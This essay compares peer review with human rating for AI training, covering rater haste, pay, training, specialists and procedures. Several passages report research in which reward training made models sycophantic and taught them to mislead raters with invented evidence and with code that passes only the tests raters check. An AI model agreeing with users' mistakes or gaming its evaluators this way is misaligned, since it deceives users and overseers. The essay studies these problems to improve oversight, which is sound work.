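A reward model's small preference can become a large one in the language model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training in which the reward difference between two answers changes the odds of the model writing one of them instead of the other:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference / λ)

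In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. A smaller λ lets training move the model further from that point.

Suppose a model initially writes the short correct answer and the long wrong one equally often, and λ is 0.1, an illustrative value. If hurried raters produce 30% of the labels, 59.5% of all labels favour the correct answer, and the trained model writes it 98% of the time. If they produce 80%, 42% of all labels favour the correct answer, and the trained model writes it only 4% of the time.

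When training amplifies preferences this strongly, the outcome for a single pair depends mostly on which answer most labels favour. Random slips don't change that, but a small bias shared by the raters can when the two answers are about equally good. Using the middle values of the estimate, haste would move a 50% preference to 55% in favour of the longer answer, and the trained model would then write the longer answer 88% of the time.

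Real training may not match the formula exactly, because reward models learn from limited data and developers can stop early or strengthen the penalty. The effect is also smaller when the model is already almost certain which answer to write.

Shapira and colleagues apply the theory to agreement with a user's mistake. In the idealised case, a reward model favours agreement when the log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive on average. This average can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose they prefer it 55% of the time on nine pairs, but only 10% of the time on a tenth. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so gentle training would make the model agree less. A few pairs in which careful raters firmly reject an error can therefore offset many in which hurried raters slightly prefer it.

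The researchers tested how common such a tilt is by generating 128 answers to each question in which a user had suggested something false. Half the answers agreed with the user and half corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the mistake more often on questions where reward models favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This supports the theory's account of amplification, but it doesn't show that raters' labels made those reward models favour agreement, or that haste played any part.

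A developer who watches only the reward model's scores may not notice the problem. Wu used damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The reward model trained with half its labels reversed chose no better than chance, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

### Models that become harder to check

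*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, 35 raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The table shows how often they approved incorrect answers and programs.

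| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong work approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Scores from a reward model that learned from people without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Scores from a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct work hardly changed.

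The raters had little time for the questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so reading one in three minutes would have required a speed of 1,250 words a minute. But no group judged the same answers without a timer, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes came from haste.

Approval of wrong answers also rose without hurried labels. It rose by 24 percentage points when the reward model had learned from people with no time limit, about the same as with Chatbot Arena votes. The trained model became better at presenting invented or selective evidence, which can fool even a person who has plenty of time.

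The programming task is closer to the example of a shared shortcut. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that could pass all the tests the raters thought of, and its code was harder to read. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

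## Do training, pay or better-matched judges help?

Training reviewers has produced small gains that fade within months. Deadlines and payments make reviewers faster but have had no measured effect on their judgement. Changing who reviews alters verdicts much more, though not always for the better. AI developers can probably expect similar results from training and selecting raters. Pay is an exception, because raters paid by the task earn more if they rush.

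### What changes a verdict

Across the 52 experiments in Boudreau's review, most interventions changed what reviewers did, such as how quickly they replied, but had little effect on how they judged the work. Verdicts changed most when different people did the judging. In his own experiment, reviewers close to a proposal's field scored it almost a point lower than reviewers further from it.

He suspects that reviewers mostly lack knowledge rather than effort or instruction. Paying reviewers can get them to start a review sooner, but it doesn't give them knowledge of a method they have never used.

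The evidence for this pattern is thin in places. Boudreau found only two published field experiments on incentives, and several training trials had fewer than a hundred reviewers, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The experiments also could not compare verdicts with the true quality of the work, and a new reviewer may change a verdict without making it more accurate.

### Training and feedback

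In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at a medical journal to a workshop, a self-study package or no training, then sent them manuscripts with deliberate errors. Soon after training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. They were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%), which was probably the right recommendation for such flawed manuscripts. The benefit had disappeared six months later.

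Boudreau counts this trial among those with no detectable improvement, but the training temporarily changed what reviewers noticed and recommended. Trained reviewers took no longer than the others, which is encouraging for people who judge under time pressure. In the speed-accuracy model described earlier, training that made each minute 20% more informative would help as much as 44% more time.

Feedback on past reviews has helped less. Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher tested it at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews*. According to Boudreau, 20 poorly rated reviewers received the editor's scores for their reviews and some general advice. Their average rating then fell by 0.13 on a five-point scale, while the average for 15 similar reviewers who didn't get this feedback rose by 0.16. A larger trial added an example of an excellent review,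 and ratings rose by 0.06 for reviewers who got feedback and by 0.12 for those who didn't. All these changes could be due to chance.

The same journal then tried mentoring. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012), the editors paired new reviewers with some of the journal's best for their first three manuscripts. The 24 mentored reviewers later averaged 3.5 out of five, and the 22 others averaged 3.4. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful gain. Houry and colleagues suggest that reviewers need prompt, detailed feedback and a quick chance to try again, which journals rarely provide.

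Longer training may do better. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, followed 78 doctoral students through an 18-week course with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, where they reviewed manuscripts under consideration at the *BMJ*. Editors who didn't know which reviews were written before the course rated the later ones 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so some of this gain may have come from the students' other work during those months. Rohmann and colleagues also didn't check whether the gain lasted.

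Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may make little or no difference to the quality of peer review. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, has little confidence in most of these results because the trials were small and poorly reported.

One of those trials involved reviewers whose working conditions were closer to those of AI raters. Reviewers at Norway's Foundation Dam each judged about 65 to 75 applications a year and earned 220 kroner (about $27) per review. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly divided 42 of them into two groups. One group received reports comparing each person's scores with the whole committee's, while the other received only general figures about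 the committee.

Individual feedback made no clear difference to agreement on scores. The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same application fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points out of ten with individual reports, and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general reports. Still, 17 of the 18 reviewers who answered wanted individual reports again.

The reports may have addressed the wrong problem. They mainly showed reviewers whether they were harsher or more lenient than their colleagues, but the later study of four Norwegian funders found that correcting for harshness would reduce disagreement by only 1.5%. Similar reports would help even less with raters who choose between two answers, because harshness hardly affects that choice.

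### Training raters

Training seems to work better when there is a definite standard to learn. Hesselberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Sattler and colleagues in which grant reviewers watched an 11-minute video on how to assign scores. Reliability was 0.89 among those who saw it and 0.61 among those who got only written information. But the reviewers were scoring descriptions that matched particular points on the scale, not real applications. Giving each description its corresponding score is more like applying a clear rubric than deciding which of two essays is better.

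Training has also had mixed results in experiments with online workers. In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2015), Tanushree Mitra, C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert collected about 68,000 labels. Screening workers for aptitude and training them improved accuracy more than changing the procedure did. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), however, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tried three quick ways of teaching people to recognise text written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Untrained people did no better than chance, and the best method raised accuracy to only 55%. The text was fluent and had few obvious signs for people to look for.

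The benefits of training may fade for raters too. Agreement among the students who labelled tweets in Setswana fell in the two months after their training, though the drop could have other causes.

Training raters on a rubric therefore looks worthwhile, especially if the developer repeats it. Developers also have an advantage over journals because their raters judge many short items, so software could tell a rater about a missed error seconds later and then show a similar case. This is close to the prompt practice that Houry and colleagues recommend. But feedback that only shows raters their colleagues' most common answer may teach them to share the same mistakes.

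### Deadlines and payments for reviewers

The best evidence on deadlines comes from an experiment by Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which Boudreau describes. The journal randomly assigned each of 2,061 reviewers to one of four offers and sent them a total of 3,397 invitations over about 20 months. The table shows three of these offers.

| Offer | Accepted the invitation | Median time until the review arrived |
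|---|---|---|
| Six-week deadline | 67.6% | 47.8 days |
| Four-week deadline | 64.1% | 35.5 days |
| Four-week deadline and $100 for meeting it | 72.0% | 27.2 days |

The shorter deadline brought the median review forward by 12 days, and the $100 payment brought it forward by another eight. The difference in acceptance rates between the two unpaid offers could be due to chance. The journal told the remaining group that it would publish each reviewer's turnaround time. This sped up reviews only slightly and made people less willing to review. Boudreau reports no measured change in reviewers' recommendations or the quality of their reviews.

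This doesn't mean that reviewers can safely work faster. A five-hour review takes up less than 1% of the hours in four weeks, so the reviewers could meet the shorter deadline by starting sooner, without spending less time on the manuscript. The researchers also found no sign that the reviewers neglected other journals to do so. A four-hour limit on each review might have produced a quite different result.

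In 2025, Cotton and colleagues reported a test of larger payments at *Critical Care Medicine*. The journal offered $250 per completed review during some two-week periods and nothing during others. Of the 414 invitations that offered payment, 206 led to a completed review, compared with 127 of the 301 that offered none, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The editors saw no difference in the quality of the reviews.

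The gain was expensive, since the journal also had to pay the people who would have reviewed for nothing. At these rates, each additional review would cost about $1,640. The result is barely statistically significant in a test that treats every invitation as independent. Because the offer changed by the fortnight, a few unusually busy or quiet fortnights could have produced some of the difference.

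For raters, the closest equivalent to a journal's deadline is the delivery date for a batch of labels. An earlier date may do no harm if raters have spare hours, but if they are already busy, it will leave fewer minutes for each pair. A three-minute timer limits working time directly, so the deadline experiment doesn't show that such a timer is harmless.

### Paying raters by the task or the hour

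A rater with a long queue can often earn more by rushing, but a reviewer who gets $250 for one manuscript can't unless another paid review is waiting. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that a rater chooses correctly 80% of the time with ten minutes per pair and 68% with three. The table compares hourly earnings under four schemes that all pay $12 an hour for careful work.

| Pay scheme | Earnings per hour at ten minutes per pair | Earnings per hour at three minutes per pair |
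|---|---|---|
| $12 an hour | $12 | $12 |
| $2 per pair | $12 | $40 |
| $2.50 per correct choice | $12 | $34 |
| $3.33 per correct choice, minus $3.33 per wrong one | $12 | $24 |

Paying raters only for correct choices still rewards haste, because spending longer on each pair improves accuracy slowly but sharply reduces the number of pairs they finish. Three-minute judgements would pay better than slower ones unless raters were fined at least about 1.7 times as much for a wrong choice as they earn for a correct one. The developer would also need to know the right answers to enough pairs to enforce these fines.

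A higher rate per task doesn't remove the incentive to hurry either. Doubling it to $4 doubles earnings at both speeds, so a rater who hurries still earns more than three times as much as one who doesn't. Hourly pay removes this incentive but gives raters no reason to work quickly. That may be why employers who pay by the hour set time targets, which can make raters hurry again.

In experiments with online workers, described in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people did more work when the rate was higher, but not better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the money didn't motivate them to take extra care. However, paying for a completed quota produced better work at lower cost than paying for each piece.

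In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not others. They concluded that bonuses help only when a worker can do better by trying harder. By that reasoning, a bonus could help a rater check a date in a chatbot's answer, but not judge a chemistry explanation without knowing any chemistry.

Peer review offers little guidance on how to pay raters, because its experiments mostly tested whether paying volunteers makes them more likely to accept a review and return it promptly. Raters already work for money. A developer could learn more by randomly assigning raters to hourly or per-task pay and comparing how often they miss known errors. The test should include pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more polished.

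### Does experience help?

Reviewers seem to disagree slightly less when they have experience with a particular funding scheme, but general reviewing experience doesn't seem to have this effect. In *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues studied 52,230 proposals to three European research schemes and 1,939 to a fourth. They measured how far each reviewer's score was from the proposal's average.

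In the first three schemes, reviewers who had already judged more proposals for the same scheme gave scores closer to the average. Judging 20 earlier proposals reduced the distance from the average by an estimated 5% in the largest scheme and 11% in the other two. Experience with related schemes had little or no effect. In the fourth scheme, where reviewers had judged only about one earlier proposal on average, experience made no clear difference.

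Seeber and colleagues think that reviewers gradually learn a scheme's criteria, the usual quality of its proposals and how colleagues score them. But they may just learn to avoid extreme scores, which would bring them closer to the average without making them better at ranking proposals. Reviewers who agree with their colleagues may also be more likely to be invited back.

The study also gives reason to doubt that heavier loads always increase disagreement. In the largest scheme, disagreement rose with workload up to about eight proposals per round, then fell. Reviewers with 28 proposals disagreed about 15% less than those with 18. Seeber and colleagues suggest that a heavier load leaves less time for each proposal but allows more comparisons, which eventually matter more. However, the programme didn't assign workloads at random and may have given more proposals to its most dependable reviewers.

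Specific experience can make people much better at judging AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. A majority vote of five frequent users misjudged only one article, while people who rarely used such tools did little better than chance. The frequent users had presumably learned to spot habits of AI writing that Clark's brief training couldn't teach. But recognising AI text is a different skill from judging whether an answer is correct.

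A developer could therefore benefit from keeping raters on the same kind of task instead of moving them between projects. It should still test whether they get better at finding errors, since experienced raters may agree more only because they have learned what the vendor expects.

### Specialists find more faults but may still disagree

Adding a specialist reviewer can improve a manuscript or change the decision on it. Boudreau describes a trial by Cobo and colleagues at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, which assigned some manuscripts an extra reviewer with training in statistics or epidemiology. The average manuscript started at 84.5 on a scale of reporting quality. After revision, manuscripts gained 4.5 points under ordinary review and 9.1 points with the extra reviewer.

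In a 2025 trial by Rethlefsen and colleagues at three *BMJ* journals, editors invited a librarian to help review articles that summarised earlier research. These articles depend on a thorough search of the literature, which librarians know how to check. When editors invited a librarian, the journals rejected 13.8 percentage points more manuscripts after the first round of review, but the quality of reporting in the remaining manuscripts did not clearly improve.

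Rethlefsen and colleagues concluded that the librarians had no measurable effect on quality. Boudreau disagrees, because the librarians may have led editors to reject the manuscripts with the weakest searches. The remaining manuscripts in both groups would then look similar. In both trials the specialist was an additional reviewer, so some of the effect may have come from having another reader.

Reviewers with more expertise don't necessarily agree more. At the four Norwegian funders, outside experts disagreed more than other reviewers did, perhaps because each noticed different real faults. If so, a funder that chose reviewers for how closely they agreed would tend to lose some of its most knowledgeable ones.

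Highly experienced raters also disagree fairly often. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared work from their own occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering designs. They typically spent more than an hour on each comparison, yet two experts agreed only about 71% of the time. InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly not specialists, agreed about 73% of the time in 2022. These figures don't show whether experts are better raters, because the experts judged much longer work and the pairs they compared may have been closer in quality.

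In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer had English teachers and online workers rate stories written by people and by a language model. The teachers rated the human-written stories higher. The workers did not reliably do so, even after strict screening, but they improved when they saw the two kinds side by side.

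The case for specialists therefore applies well to AI outputs when an answer contains errors that only they would recognise. It is weaker for tone or general helpfulness, where an expert may want more technical detail than an ordinary user. Lawyers were advertised at $400 an hour and copywriters at $45, so a developer has good reason to send lawyers only the questions that need them.

### Testing people on the work itself

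Credentials are a poor guide to who will review well. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' backgrounds did little to predict inconsistency.

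Testing people on a real review may work better. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, recruited students and recent graduates to review for ICML. Each candidate reviewed one unpublished paper. The organisers picked the best 52 of the 134 who finished and offered them advice throughout the conference. Only 12% of these recruits would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers.

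The senior researchers overseeing the reviews didn't know who the recruits were. They rated the recruits' reviews 2.26 out of three on average, compared with 2.08 for everyone else's. Mentoring all 52 recruits took about half as much work as one senior researcher normally did for the conference.

However, the recruits averaged only 3.0 papers each, while other reviewers averaged 5.4. The recruits had also asked for nearly all the papers they received, and their expertise matched those papers more closely. The result could come from selection, mentoring, lighter loads or better matching, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The recruits' reviews were also 67% longer. Since padding raised the ratings of NeurIPS reviews, length alone may explain part of the difference.

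AI developers already use a version of this approach when they give raters a qualification test. Longer tests are better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose the pass mark is 75%, and the developer wants raters who are right 80% of the time rather than 65%. With 20 pairs, about 80% of the stronger candidates would pass, but so would 25% of the weaker ones. With 100 pairs, the figures would be about 91% and 2%.

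The choice of answer key matters too. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2023), Lining Zhang and colleagues screened online workers who judged summaries. The workers who passed agreed strongly with one another but less well with experts, so screening for agreement can select people who make the same mistakes.

An untimed test may also select the wrong people for timed work. Someone who scores 85% with unlimited time may do worse under a three-minute limit than someone who scores 80% but reads faster. Developers should therefore test candidates under the job's time limit, ideally with some of the pairs at the end of a long session.

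## Do changes to the procedure help?

Averaging more independent verdicts reliably reduces random error but not shared bias. Adjusting scores for rater harshness and making workloads much lighter seem to change agreement very little, and panel discussion mostly increases agreement within the same panel. AI assistance helps people when the AI is right and tends to mislead them when it is wrong. Developers can also show raters the same item twice to see whether they change their minds, which journals can rarely do.

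### More judges per item

Several researchers have studied when adding another reviewer stops being worth the cost. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites one study that put the best trade-off at five evaluators, and another that found panels most reliable with about ten members. But unless the pool of reviewers grows, getting more reviews for each proposal increases every reviewer's workload, and *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* warns that this can lead to "reviewer fatigue".

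*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) modelled a conference where rejected papers can be resubmitted. Collecting more than three reviews per paper rarely improved outcomes, but making reviews more accurate often did. One reason is that a conference with few reviews per paper can set a higher bar for acceptance, which discourages people with weak papers from resubmitting until they get lucky. That reason doesn't apply to AI rating, because nobody resubmits a rejected answer.

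In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how much majority voting improves raters' accuracy. They had 475 online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, with about five and a half ratings per sentence. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, five votes would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting produced little more than a third of that gain, presumably because many raters misjudged the same sentences.

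A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between collecting three labels on one pair of answers and one label on each of three pairs. For training, spreading the labels is usually better, because the reward model combines evidence from similar pairs. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where each pair's verdict is used individually.

One way to save money is to collect two labels per pair and ask for a third only when they differ. If raters agree 73% of the time, this takes 2.27 labels per pair on average and gives the same verdicts as a majority of three. It still fails when two hurried raters take the same shortcut, because they agree and no third rater checks the pair.

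### Forms and checklists

A structured form makes reviewers answer the same questions, so none of them can skip the statistics, for example. In *Structured peer review* (2024), Mario Malički and Bahar Mehmani studied 107 manuscripts at 23 journals that had started asking reviewers nine set questions. The two reviewers of a manuscript gave the same recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 31% at those journals in earlier years. The comparison wasn't randomised, and raw agreement can also rise if reviewers start to favour one recommendation. Reviewers agreed least on the harder questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions.

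Merely suggesting that reviewers use a reporting checklist seems to help less. Cobo and colleagues also tested this in their trial of extra reviewers, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, and it made no clear difference.

For raters, the equivalent is a rubric with a separate box for each criterion. This should help most with errors that a specific question can reveal, such as a missing warning in a medical answer. But four extra questions at 15 seconds each would take a third of a three-minute limit. Separate boxes also don't guarantee that raters will judge each criterion independently, since padding a NeurIPS review raised its scores on all four criteria.

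### Correcting for harshness

A conference can try to correct for harsh reviewers by subtracting each reviewer's average from their scores. This can make the scores less accurate when reviewers have only a few papers each, because an average of four scores, for example, depends more on which papers the reviewer got than on how harsh the reviewer is.

The variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014 show the size of the problem. Quality accounts for 46% of the variation in uncorrected scores. If each reviewer has n randomly assigned papers, the share after correction, with variances of 1.28 for quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, is:

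share due to quality = (1 − 1/n) × 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27)

With four papers per reviewer, the share falls to 38%. It takes 12 papers to get back to 46%, and the share can never exceed 50%. Adjusting scores only part of the way avoids the drop, but the share still can't exceed 50%.

Correction is better suited to raters who grade hundreds of answers against a rubric, because their average scores are more precise. When raters choose between two answers, there is almost nothing to correct.

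### Discussing a verdict or averaging independent ones

Grant reviewers mostly like panel discussion. Those surveyed in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) approved of how it clarified differing opinions, though some complained that members not assigned to a proposal took little part. It is harder to tell whether discussion makes verdicts more reliable or only increases agreement.

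Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues tested whether discussion makes reviews more reliable by having two panels in Finland judge the same 65 medical proposals. Agreement between the panels was low, at about 0.23 according to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* It was much the same whether the researchers used the scores agreed after discussion or the average of reviewers' earlier scores, so discussion did not measurably improve reliability. Carnes and Pier's results for the NIH fit this, since discussion there increased agreement within each panel but not between panels.

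Astronomers submit about 1,700 proposals in a typical recent year for time on ALMA, a large radio telescope array in Chile. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analysed more than 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025. Before panels met, two members ranked a random pair of proposals in the same order 56 to 57% of the time, which corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.2. After discussion, they agreed on 63 to 71% of pairs. No second panel discussed the same proposals, so the rise could reflect corrected mistakes or deference to persuasive colleagues.

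Discussion is expensive as well. Averaging independent scores avoids the meeting altogether, which makes it the better default for both reviewers and raters.

Raters could still usefully discuss what their instructions mean. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each may answer consistently, so showing them the same items again won't reveal the difference. A short meeting about a sample of disagreements might reveal it, provided the raters have already recorded their own verdicts and the developer keeps them.

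### Saving effort for hard cases

Many journals save reviewers' time by rejecting unpromising manuscripts before sending them out. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a randomised trial by Johnston and colleagues in which early screening by editors shortened the average review time compared with the usual process. In *Global Health Action at 15*, one public health journal reports rejecting about half its submissions at this stage and about half of the rest after review.

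Boudreau found that reviewers are better at filtering out weak work than at ranking good work, so screening suits their strengths. But a journal doesn't normally learn what reviewers would have thought of the manuscripts it screened out. It could find out by sending a small random sample of those manuscripts for review anyway.

AI developers can use a model to do the screening. Jain and colleagues had an AI fact-checker judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. For the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human majority verdict instead. On those sentences, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the combination raised overall accuracy from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%.

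No person saw the AI's mistakes on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. From these figures, those were about 125 of its roughly 236 errors. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same data, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on other data.

A broader test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but often on different items, so always picking whichever was right would have given 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of people or AI alone.

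Screening also leaves people with the harder cases. If a client set the expected time per task when the queue included easy pairs, that time will be too short once a model has removed them. The client would need to allow more time, or the hard cases would get less care than screening was meant to give them.

### Smaller loads spread over more people

ALMA made an unusually large cut to reviewers' workloads. Until 2019, panels of six to eight astronomers read about a hundred proposals each. From 2021, most applicants had to name a team member who would rank ten other proposals without meeting other reviewers. ALMA rejected the team's own proposal if that person didn't submit the rankings. In 2018, 146 people wrote an average of 97 reviews each. In 2025, 1,106 people wrote an average of 14 each, which is more than ten because some took more than one set.

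Agreement was 56 to 57% with the lighter load, the same as in the panels before discussion. If reading a hundred proposals had badly worn out the panel members, agreement should have risen. The new pool included students and recent graduates, but this doesn't seem to have hidden an improvement, because agreement varied by only about a percentage point with career stage.

The change was not an experiment, and ALMA started hiding applicants' names at about the same time and later changed how it matched reviewers to proposals. Agreement is also a poor test of fatigue if tired reviewers share a bias. Panel members could also have spread their reading over many days. Still, the data make it unlikely that heavy loads caused a large rise in random error.

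Fellow reviewers who saw only the written comments rated 54% of the 2025 reviews as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. There is no comparable figure for the panels. Forcing people to take part may cause some of the low-quality reviews. With ten reviews per proposal, an applicant has about a 65% chance of getting at least one low-quality review.

A cap at one organisation doesn't limit a reviewer's total load either. *Evaluating the "Learning on Graphs" Conference Experience* (Rieck and Coupette, 2023) describes a small conference that gave almost all its reviewers three papers or fewer. About 30% of the reviewers who responded to a survey were also reviewing for the much larger ICLR at the same time, typically five or six papers. Authors who responded were mostly satisfied, but they were only about a tenth of all authors, and the conference had also vetted its reviewers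 and offered prizes.

Raters who work for several platforms could get around a daily cap, and might need to if it reduced their income. Spreading work over more people also gives each rater less practice. Jain and colleagues found that unassisted raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% by the third round of experiments, a larger gain than majority voting had produced in the first round.

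Those raters may have improved partly because they took more time. Judging by the number of ratings per hour, they spent about 4.6 minutes per item in the third round, up from 2.4 in the first. The third-round figure combines people who had AI help with people who didn't, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from slowing down.

### Lotteries, ties and abstentions

Some funders draw lots among proposals that reviewers can't reliably tell apart. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for a small-grants scheme, once reviewers have decided which proposals are good enough. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues report that 63% of applicants who answered a survey favoured the lottery for those grants, but only 40% favoured one for other types of grant.

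A lottery saves the hours that a panel would spend debating small differences, and it stops names or fashionable topics from deciding close calls, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgement. It also discards whatever information the reviewers' ranking contained. That would have been very little for the strong NIH applications that Pier and colleagues studied, where reliability was near zero.

The equivalent change in AI rating is to let raters say that two answers are equally good. Suppose 40% of raters have a real preference between two answers, split evenly, and the other 60% see no difference. If that 60% have to choose, and pick the longer answer 64% of the time, as people did with padded reviews, the longer answer gets 58% of the votes. Under the amplification formula used earlier, with λ at 0.1, the trained model would then write the longer answer about 97% of the time. If they can declare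 a tie instead, and the developer counts it as half a vote for each answer, each answer gets 50% of the votes and training favours neither.

Raters also need a separate way to say that they can't judge. Two chemists' verdict of "equally good" should bring the scores closer together, but a rater's failure to understand an answer should not. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to opinion surveys changes the pattern of answers dramatically, because many people otherwise invent an opinion to be cooperative.

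Ties and abstentions both let a tired rater avoid choosing between two outputs. If the share of ties rises towards the end of a session on randomly ordered pairs, raters have probably stopped looking for differences. Abstentions need monitoring too, because raters probably skip the hardest pairs, and training without those pairs would leave gaps in what the reward model learns.

### AI help for reviewers

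In late 2024, ICLR ran a large randomised trial of AI feedback on reviews for its 2025 conference. For the trial, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that read a review alongside the submitted paper and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer, who could ignore them. It looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system cost about 50 cents per review.

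Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Scores changed no more than in the control group. Acceptance rates were 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. That probably overstates the benefit, because the sample contained only cases where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. The revised reviews also tended to be longer, which could have made them look better.

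Reviewers' own accounts are lukewarm. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had used the system and interviewed nine. In the survey, 78.4% said they had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% said they had done so. The second figure is twice the rate in the trial, so the respondents were probably more enthusiastic than most. More experienced reviewers revised less. Some people found the suggestions redundant or superficial, and a few blamed their own lack of time or motivation.

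AAAI, another AI conference, had a model write whole reviews alongside the human ones, for less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses in which people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Authors and reviewers are well placed to notice when a review misreads an equation, but a survey doesn't show which reviews led to better decisions.

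AI feedback on a finished review can improve its wording and coverage without replacing the reviewer's verdict. The ICLR trial supports this fairly well, but it provides no evidence that the verdicts became more accurate.

### AI help for raters

Developers pay raters for their judgment, which an AI suggestion can replace. Shi and colleagues had raters choose from up to three answers proposed by Sonnet, shown in random order with short reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on items where Sonnet's answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, which split each task into steps and used Gemini to fill in most of the answers, showed a similar fall.

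A developer who employs raters to catch the AI's mistakes would lose 44% of the catches with the first method, though the average would look almost unchanged. The researchers caution that the comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

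The form of the help matters. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their fact-checking assistant on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
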